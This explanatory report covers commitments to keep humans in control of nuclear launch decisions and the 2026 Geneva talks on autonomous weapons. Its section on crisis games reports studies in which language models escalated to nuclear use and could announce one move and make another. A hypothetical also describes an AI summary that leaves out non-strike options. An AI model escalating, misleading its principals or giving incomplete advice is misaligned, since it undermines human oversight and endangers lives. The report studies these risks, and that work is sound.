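People often summarize the best-known promises as "a human in the loop", but their wording differs. The table quotes the American statute from ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. The other quotations come from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026.

| Who and when | What they committed to | Does it reach warning and advice? |
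|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, through the word "informing" |
| United States and China, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| US statute, December 2024 | AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | Partly: it covers the checking of orders but does not mention early warning |
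| United States, May 2026 | A human "in the loop", in all cases, for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Yes |
| Russia, 2026 | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |

Britain had already promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI. It endorsed similar language at a 2024 summit in Seoul. France cited the joint 2022 commitment again in its report to this year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American entry for May 2026 comes from the Trump administration's report to the same conference, so the United States has kept this policy under a new president, although much of its other AI policy ended with the change.

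*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) describes the statement that President Biden and President Xi made in Lima on November 16, 2024. The statement has not led to detailed rules. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 says that people must take "ultimate responsibility" and that weapons must be under human control. That wording settles little, because a leader could be responsible for a system without approving each thing it does.

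Russia accepts human control as an important limit on military AI but wants to choose how to exercise it. In December 2024 it opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the term has no clear legal definition. India and Pakistan have endorsed human control over nuclear use. The Arms Control Association lists no such commitment from Israel or North Korea.

The American statute is a statement of policy and contains no penalty. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the statute allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. Two Senate bills would go further in different ways. One would bar the Pentagon from using AI to execute a nuclear launch, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*.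 The other, a draft bill (U.S. Senate, 2026), would let the defense secretary designate high-consequence uses of AI, a category that includes any use relating to nuclear command. The launch ban is firmer, but the second bill's broader category would cover the software used to inform a president whether an attack is under way.

### A human decision based on a machine's account

Suppose a president has six minutes to respond to a warning of an attack. An AI summary puts the probability of an attack at 94% and lists three responses, all nuclear strikes. The president picks the smallest. This would satisfy the US–China statement because a person made the decision, even if the warning was false and the software left out the option of waiting for radar confirmation.

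Erskine and Miller (*Computer says, "war"?*, 2026) warn that leaders in this position may just approve outputs they cannot understand or check. Kimball (*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, 2026) is concerned about menus of options that leave out more creative solutions. Slovic and Lin (*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, 2026) add that AI could overwhelm a leader with information. Automation bias could make all of these problems worse, as it could for officers reviewing target lists.

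The promise by the United States, Britain and France to keep people involved in actions "critical" to "informing" the decision should rule out the worst versions of this. But nobody has defined which actions are "critical" or how much involvement is enough. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found that states don't even share a definition of "human in the loop".

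The president may also receive several AI-generated accounts. The United States has 18 intelligence organizations, and Erskine and Miller expect many of them to build their own tools. Conflicting accounts would be awkward in a crisis, but they would at least show that the evidence was uncertain. If staff merged them into one recommendation to save time, the president would lose that warning.

AI can also influence a nuclear decision without being part of the command system. Better surveillance could help a rival find mobile missiles, and better ocean sensors could help it find submarines. A leader who expects to lose those weapons has a reason to use them early, and a promise to keep humans in control of launch would not remove that reason.

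Similar problems arise in any decision to go to war. Erskine and Miller describe two ways AI could contribute to such a decision. Automated defenses could start a conflict by themselves, for example if an uncrewed submarine failed to recognize a warning shot and fired back. More often, software would advise people by predicting an enemy's next move. US special forces contractors have reportedly tested such tools to predict Taliban attacks.

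This advice could be useful, because software doesn't get tired and could remind an exhausted cabinet of an option it had dropped. But a government has to justify going to war to its own citizens and to other states, and "the model predicted an attack" is a poor justification if nobody can explain the prediction. Investigators can at least examine the minutes and intelligence reports behind a human decision, as a British inquiry did after the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

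International rules barely cover such advice. An American-led declaration on military AI, which 51 countries had signed by November 2023, deals mainly with weapons and the conduct of war, and much less with software that helps a government decide whether to fight.

### Language models in crisis games

Researchers have tested what language models recommend in a crisis by having them play the leaders of states. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, with ten runs of each of three scenarios per model. Most models escalated, often suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. The study had no human players for comparison.

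Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison the same year in *Human vs. Machine*. They gave OpenAI's models a fictional US–China crisis that 214 national security experts had also played. The scenario included no nuclear options. The models' choices broadly matched the experts', but they could be more aggressive and shifted when details of the scenario changed. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices.

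The most alarming results come from Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers through 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each turn, both sides chose at the same moment from 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They could also announce one move and make another. The results were:

- 95% of games included the use of tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for a battlefield
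- 76% included threats of a strategic nuclear attack
- three moves reached all-out nuclear war, but only one by choice, because the game's random accidents caused the other two
- no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions

Deadlines mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

The rules of the game probably explain much of this. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. Escalation therefore helped a model win, whereas a real leader would expect retaliation. No human officers played the game, so it is unclear whether they would have done much better under the same rules.

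A larger study found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and varied the country and the wording. Eight models answered each version five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

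GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the different results can't be due only to the choice of models. They differ partly because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. If each player had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, about 47% of games of average length would include nuclear use (1 − 0.98³¹). That is about half of Payne's 95%, and his rules, deadlines and repeated moves probably account for much of the rest.

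The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asked only once couldn't know that the next answer might be different. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear strategy. Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

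Better instructions may help. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes substantially reduced escalation in a wargame from an earlier study. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use such models in planning, but it also confirms how easily the instructions change the advice. An official in a crisis may write them carelessly.

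These games can show that a model is inconsistent or that a deadline makes it more aggressive, which is reason enough to test any model before it advises a military staff. They don't measure how likely a nuclear war is, because no model had the authority to launch anything and no leader had to decide whether to follow its advice. Multiple-choice answers also leave out many diplomatic options. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time. A more useful experiment would give experienced officers the same crisis with and without a model's advice and measure how the advice changed their decisions. Jensen and colleagues recommend this kind of research, and also collecting experts' answers to the scenarios in their study.

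### Why this promise was easier to make, and whether anyone could check it

Most nuclear diplomacy is going badly. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement on a final document. Yet Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that states may find it easier to cooperate on AI in nuclear weapons than on other questions about AI or nuclear weapons.

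One reason some states have made this promise is that their leaders already want to keep control of nuclear weapons. Automating the launch would take the most important military decision away from the president or party leader. It would also bring little military benefit to a state whose submarines can survive an attack and retaliate hours later. States also have less incentive to match a rival's automation when a single accident could destroy both countries. By contrast, a drone with a jammed radio may be useless without autonomy, so a promise to keep a person in control of every conventional strike would put an army at a disadvantage in daily fighting.

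The promise was also easy to make because it is vague. States committed themselves to human control without having to say what they would stop doing. They would probably find it much harder to agree on a rule keeping AI out of early warning, because several of them want to use it there.

Verification would be very hard because, as with drones, human control depends on software. A state is unlikely to show a rival its launch software, since the rival might learn how to disable the system. The Soviet Union hid Perimeter for years while American satellites counted its missiles. A secret automatic launcher gives a government little leverage in bargaining, but Perimeter shows that a government may want one for other reasons.

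Some safeguards don't depend on trusting a rival. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls on every nuclear-armed state to review its own systems for ways AI could cause an accident. Each state would benefit from finding its own faults, even if no other state did. Kimball wants regular reports by military officials, independent audits, and automatic "firebreaks" that block AI-enabled actions leading toward nuclear use. Outsiders would struggle to check the firebreaks, but the reports would at least give governments something specific to ask about.

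Kimball also wants states to give up plans for prompt retaliation. They could do this partly by storing some warheads away from their missiles. Inspectors could check this more easily than they could check software, but a state that returned the warheads to its missiles during a crisis might appear to be preparing an attack. Still, a president who did not have to decide within minutes could ask what the radars showed before relying on a computer's summary.

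## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Several nuclear-armed states have promised that people will control any use of nuclear weapons. Governments have no comparable agreement on conventional weapons, although they have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014. In September 2026 the 128 countries in those talks agreed on a working definition of an autonomous weapon and a set of possible rules, but in November they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

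### A convention that needs everyone's consent

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty. Its limits on particular weapons, such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, are in separate protocols, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could become another.

The members decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. If each of the 128 states independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸). Governments influence one another, so the real odds are different, but a proposal with almost universal support can easily fail. The advantage of consensus is that any text that passes has the consent of the countries that build and use the weapons.

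Campaigners often cite the protocol on blinding lasers because states adopted it in 1995, before any army had used such weapons widely. But armies had little need for a laser designed to blind people, whereas many want autonomy for tasks ranging from shooting down missiles to finding tanks.

### Twelve years of drafting

Diplomats and experts first met informally in May 2014. Two years later the CCW's members set up a formal group of governmental experts, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. In 2023 the members told the group to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same rules without deciding whether they would be binding.

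The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft in 2024 and revised it repeatedly over 30 days of formal meetings. Near the end of those meetings, in March 2026, support for negotiating a treaty based on the draft grew within a week from just over 40 states to more than 70, after a group of African states joined (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*).

The group adopted its text on September 4. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria still thought the text was a solid basis for negotiations.

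### Which systems the definition covers

The expert group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The group argued over the details until the last day. A few hours before the adoption, in den Bosch read into the record how the group understood the definition. Two points in the United Nations transcript of that session matter in practice.

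First, the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended it for. Delegations had proposed definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function, but the group did not adopt them. Second, telling a weapon what class of object to attack does not exclude it from the definition, but it is excluded if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation.

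| System | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile-defense battery such as Patriot | Yes, even in semi-automatic mode | It is capable of running a whole engagement by itself |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Probably not | The pilot chooses the particular vehicle |
| Drone that searches an area for a type of tank | Yes | The commander chooses only a class of target |
| Target-recommendation program such as Maven or Lavender | No, as long as a person has to order the strike | The software cannot engage anything |

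The first row may surprise governments that think of Patriot as an ordinary defensive system. Unlike the US senior review, the Geneva definition has no exception for supervised defensive weapons. The rules for autonomous weapons would therefore apply to Patriot, but the definition doesn't make it illegal.

The second row could change with a software update. The Fourth Law, the Ukrainian company whose drones lock on to a vehicle the pilot has chosen, plans to add automatic targeting. The drone would then be capable of choosing a target, so the definition would cover it even if the pilot never switched that function on.

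The last row leaves out the largest current use of AI in targeting. The Geneva rules would not have applied to Lavender, because an Israeli officer still approved each name, even if the review took only 20 seconds. Existing humanitarian law would apply, but it already did in 2023, when Lavender was in use.

### What the text prohibits and requires

The July draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects commanders cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called this provision essential. Using a drone that kept learning during its mission and started attacking new kinds of vehicle would probably violate it.

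Most of the text regulates autonomous weapons instead of banning them. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered three days before the adoption, lists what the draft then asked of human judgment and control:

- a responsible chain of command has to oversee the weapon, so that a person can assess whether its use is lawful
- commanders have to limit the scale, type of target, duration, area and number of attacks
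- only a person may change the weapon's targets or mission
- people have to be able to deactivate or neutralize the weapon

The draft also called for realistic testing and for weapons whose behavior is predictable, reliable and traceable. In den Bosch told the September preparatory meeting that the adopted text contains prohibitions, specifies how people exercise control, and sets out measures to reduce risk and assign responsibility.

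In 2003, Patriot would probably have met all four conditions on human control. It had a chain of command, it fired only at certain kinds of target, and its crew could abort an interceptor in flight. It still shot down two friendly aircraft. Rules like these can require an off switch, but whether the crew knows when to use it depends on training and communications.

The draft lost several provisions during the talks. Two days before the end, it still banned making weapons that nobody could use lawfully. In den Bosch removed this ban on September 3, explaining that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty to some delegations and that "should" might weaken duties states already have. He suggested that the ban could return in later negotiations, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria, Brazil, Cuba and New Zealand regretted the removal.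 According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Chile also objected that the new draft no longer treated explainability as equal to predictability and reliability.

The ICRC's two main requests were already missing from the July draft. The ICRC wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because software would have to recognize when a soldier is wounded or surrendering. It also wanted to limit autonomous attacks to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus becomes a legitimate target while it carries troops, but the troops may have left by the time the weapon finds it. The limit on objects would probably have ruled out the Russian drone sent to choose a target at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, since a propane tank isn't military by nature.

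Some governments thought they were conceding little. On the final evening, for example, Türkiye's delegate accepted the text on the understanding that it created no new obligations, that "must" described only duties states already had, and that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members began meeting on November 16 to decide what to do with the text. A bloc of seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Jurist reports that halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such negotiations or were open to them. If all 98 are CCW members, they make up 77% of the membership, enough to win a two-thirds vote in an ordinary conference.

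The talks ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday, November 21. The conference did not adopt the negotiating mandate. It gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument, and postponed deciding whether that instrument will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

Accounts differ on who was responsible for the failure of the final session. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, attributes it to Russia. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and Jurist also name the United States. According to Jurist, Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Either country's opposition would have been enough to prevent agreement.

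Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward". That is partly fair, since the group had previously worked only on "elements" and now must write an instrument. But the group still needs consensus, so the countries that refused a binding treaty in 2026 can refuse again in 2028. The Pentagon expects its Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating in October 2027, before the mandate is halfway through its second year.

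### Where the main states stand

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could even help forces comply with humanitarian law. It still wants each state to choose its own form of human control. Russia has a veto in the CCW and says that discussing these weapons anywhere else would be counterproductive.

China has supported a ban in principle since 2018, but only on weapons that fit a very narrow description. In papers it submitted to the expert group, an unacceptable autonomous weapon has five features:

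1. It is lethal.
2. No person intervenes at any point in its operation.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills regardless of conditions or targets.
5. It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

Few armies would want such a weapon, and none of the systems in the table above is close to being one. A ban that used this definition would let China support a treaty without giving up anything it is known to be building. In September China nevertheless accepted a text with a much broader definition, and its delegate said China had made concessions. The broader definition is only a working one, so China can return to its own when states discuss a binding instrument.

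Britain has long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. At the preparatory meeting it praised the September text and asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support", but did not call for a treaty. India has been more openly opposed and was one of four countries to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. During the September drafting it said the rules had to be practical for armed forces and should not prejudge whether an instrument would be binding. India also warned, with Armenia's support, that these weapons could be diverted to other users.

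Ukraine's survival may depend on the weapons that other states want to limit. When the General Assembly voted on another resolution in 2024, 166 states supported it and three, including Russia, opposed it. Ukraine abstained, as did Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states. All of these states border Russia or Ukraine, which suggests that fear of Russia influenced their votes more than any doubt about humanitarian law.

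### What a commander would have to do

The states also disagree about what to call the human role. Suppose a commander wants a drone to hunt for military trucks along a road for 40 minutes without a radio link. The table gives a plausible reading of what each term would require in this case.

| Term | Where it comes from | What the commander would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | The ICRC, campaigners and many states | Understand how the drone picks a truck and be able to stop it, which is probably impossible without a link |
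| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Earlier Geneva drafts | Decide how much control this road needs; on an empty road, limits set before launch might be enough |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | US policy | Set the area, time and type of target, and use a tested weapon |
| Good faith human judgement and care | A US proposal of March 2026 | Honestly and carefully conclude that the mission is lawful |
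| Meaningful human command | A 2026 proposal | Take charge of the mission's aims and limits, though perhaps not of each attack |

The main disagreement is about when people must exercise control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Robert in den Bosch asked before a May 2025 consultation whether humanitarian law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and attacks a target, or whether people can exercise control earlier. If they can, a commander could choose the road and hours for an attack and then send the drone. If they can't, the drone needs a link to an operator or has to stay on the ground.

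The American proposal would be the hardest to enforce. A commander who sent the drone down a road full of refugees might have acted in good faith after reading an outdated report. Humanitarian law also considers what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available, whereas "good faith" emphasizes what this commander believed. According to Varella, many delegations rejected the phrase as too weak. American diplomats had objected that "human control" does not appear in existing humanitarian law. Pakistan replied that states should ask whether the safeguards work rather than whether the wording is already established.

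The September text seems to settle on "control and human judgement", the phrase that the Turkish delegate and in den Bosch both used. Human Rights Watch had urged states to put "human" before both nouns. Read literally, the new word order lets a computer exercise the control as long as a person exercises the judgment. The accompanying list of duties makes this reading hard to defend, but a government that wanted more automation could try. Türkiye has already recorded its view that the phrase doesn't require constant direct control.

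The term "meaningful human command" would suit officers, who are already responsible for the missions they order, but a commander can be responsible for a mission without being able to stop it.

### Could anyone check compliance?

Human control is hard to verify because it depends on software, which no army wants a rival to study. Even if inspectors could read the software, engineers could install a different version the next day.

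Records are a more promising approach. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a method that would work roughly like this:

1. For every attack, the weapon's owner stores the sensor images and the operator's commands.
2. A computer turns the file into a short code, called a *hash*, which changes if anyone alters the file.
3. The owner sends only the hash to an international inspectorate, so the images stay secret.
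4. If another state disputes an attack, the owner hands over the file.
5. Inspectors recalculate the hash. If it matches, nobody has changed the file since the attack.

Inspectors could also ask for files at random. If 5% of the recorded attacks had no human decision behind them, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But the method would be better at showing that an honest state had kept to the rules than at catching a dishonest one, which could leave those attacks out of the log or record an operator pressing a button without looking at the screen.

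Wreckage gives some independent evidence. The Russian drones near Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for contact with an operator, which at least ruled out remote control. If a rule required a working link to an operator for certain attacks, the hardware would therefore give some evidence of whether an army had complied, although the army could still fit an antenna and not use it.

Some treaties work without inspections. Armies seem to have obeyed the protocol on blinding lasers, probably because they lost little by doing so. But the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which also lacks inspections, and then ran a huge secret weapons program. The Soviet case is more relevant to autonomous weapons, because armies would lose more by giving up autonomy.

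### The case for a treaty

Supporters of a treaty argue that the laws of war were written on the assumption that a person would judge each attack, and give no guidance for cases where nobody can. Austria also warned the preparatory meeting that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. Russia replies that existing law is enough, and it is right about the principles, since no autonomous weapon may lawfully attack civilians. But an officer can't tell from the principles whether 40 minutes or four hours is too long to let a drone search for targets on its own. A treaty could at least require the officer to set a time limit and record it.

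In an Ipsos poll for Stop Killer Robots, taken in 28 countries around the start of 2021, 61% of adults opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war and 21% supported it. But opinion depends heavily on the question. In experiments that Horowitz published in 2016, Americans became much more willing to develop these weapons when they heard that other countries or armed groups were doing so. A government that wants to avoid a treaty could probably win over many voters by saying that Russia or China is developing them.

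The strength of the objection about military disadvantage depends on which rule states adopt. Limits on time and area would hinder a well-run force only slightly, and the US directive already requires them. The ICRC's "by nature" rule would hinder it more. Under that rule, a Ukrainian drone could attack an army truck behind the front but would have to ignore a civilian truck carrying shells, and Russia would soon disguise its army trucks as civilian ones. Of the three, a ban on targeting people would hinder Ukraine the most, because it uses drones to make up for its shortage of soldiers.

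A ban on autonomous weapons that target people might still be the best place to start. Such weapons pose the greatest danger to civilians, and, as the ICRC points out, police forces and armed groups could obtain them too. A drone that recognizes people would be useful to almost anybody, including criminal gangs that have little use for one that recognizes tanks. The ban would also be easier to define than human control, since investigators could examine what kinds of target the software had learned to recognize, as Ukrainian experts did with the captured Russian code.

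### A treaty outside the convention

Some campaigners have given up on consensus. The day the conference ended, the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for taking the issue elsewhere. The UN General Assembly is one possibility because it can start negotiations by a vote. In its most recent resolution on the subject, the Assembly still asked the CCW to finish its text "with a view to future negotiations", and the United States and Russia opposed even that.

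States have twice bypassed the CCW to ban a weapon. In 1996 its members tightened the rules on landmines but would not ban antipersonnel mines. Canada invited willing governments to write their own treaty, and 122 of them signed it 14 months later. Norway did the same for cluster bombs, and participating governments agreed on a text 15 months after their first meeting. The CCW's talks on autonomous weapons will have lasted 14 years by the end of 2028.

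Neither treaty includes the United States, Russia, China or India. Members of the mine treaty have still destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and fewer manufacturers now make them. But after Russia invaded Ukraine, Poland, Finland and the Baltic states left the treaty because they wanted mines to defend their borders. These countries would face similar pressure to keep autonomous weapons.

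A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would mostly bind countries that don't have them. Member states would destroy few weapons at first, because the main buyers would not join and a ban on software would involve no stockpiles to count. The treaty could still discourage companies and banks in member states from helping to build the weapons, and it could include the ban on targeting people that the CCW text lacks.

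The 98 states don't have to choose yet. If they left the Geneva talks now, the major powers would face much less pressure and would probably write a weaker text. But the seven-country bloc could draft its own treaty during 2027 and 2028 and announce that the treaty will open for signature if the CCW produces only voluntary rules. Russia might not care, but Britain and other governments that want to keep the subject in the CCW would have a reason to make the talks succeed.
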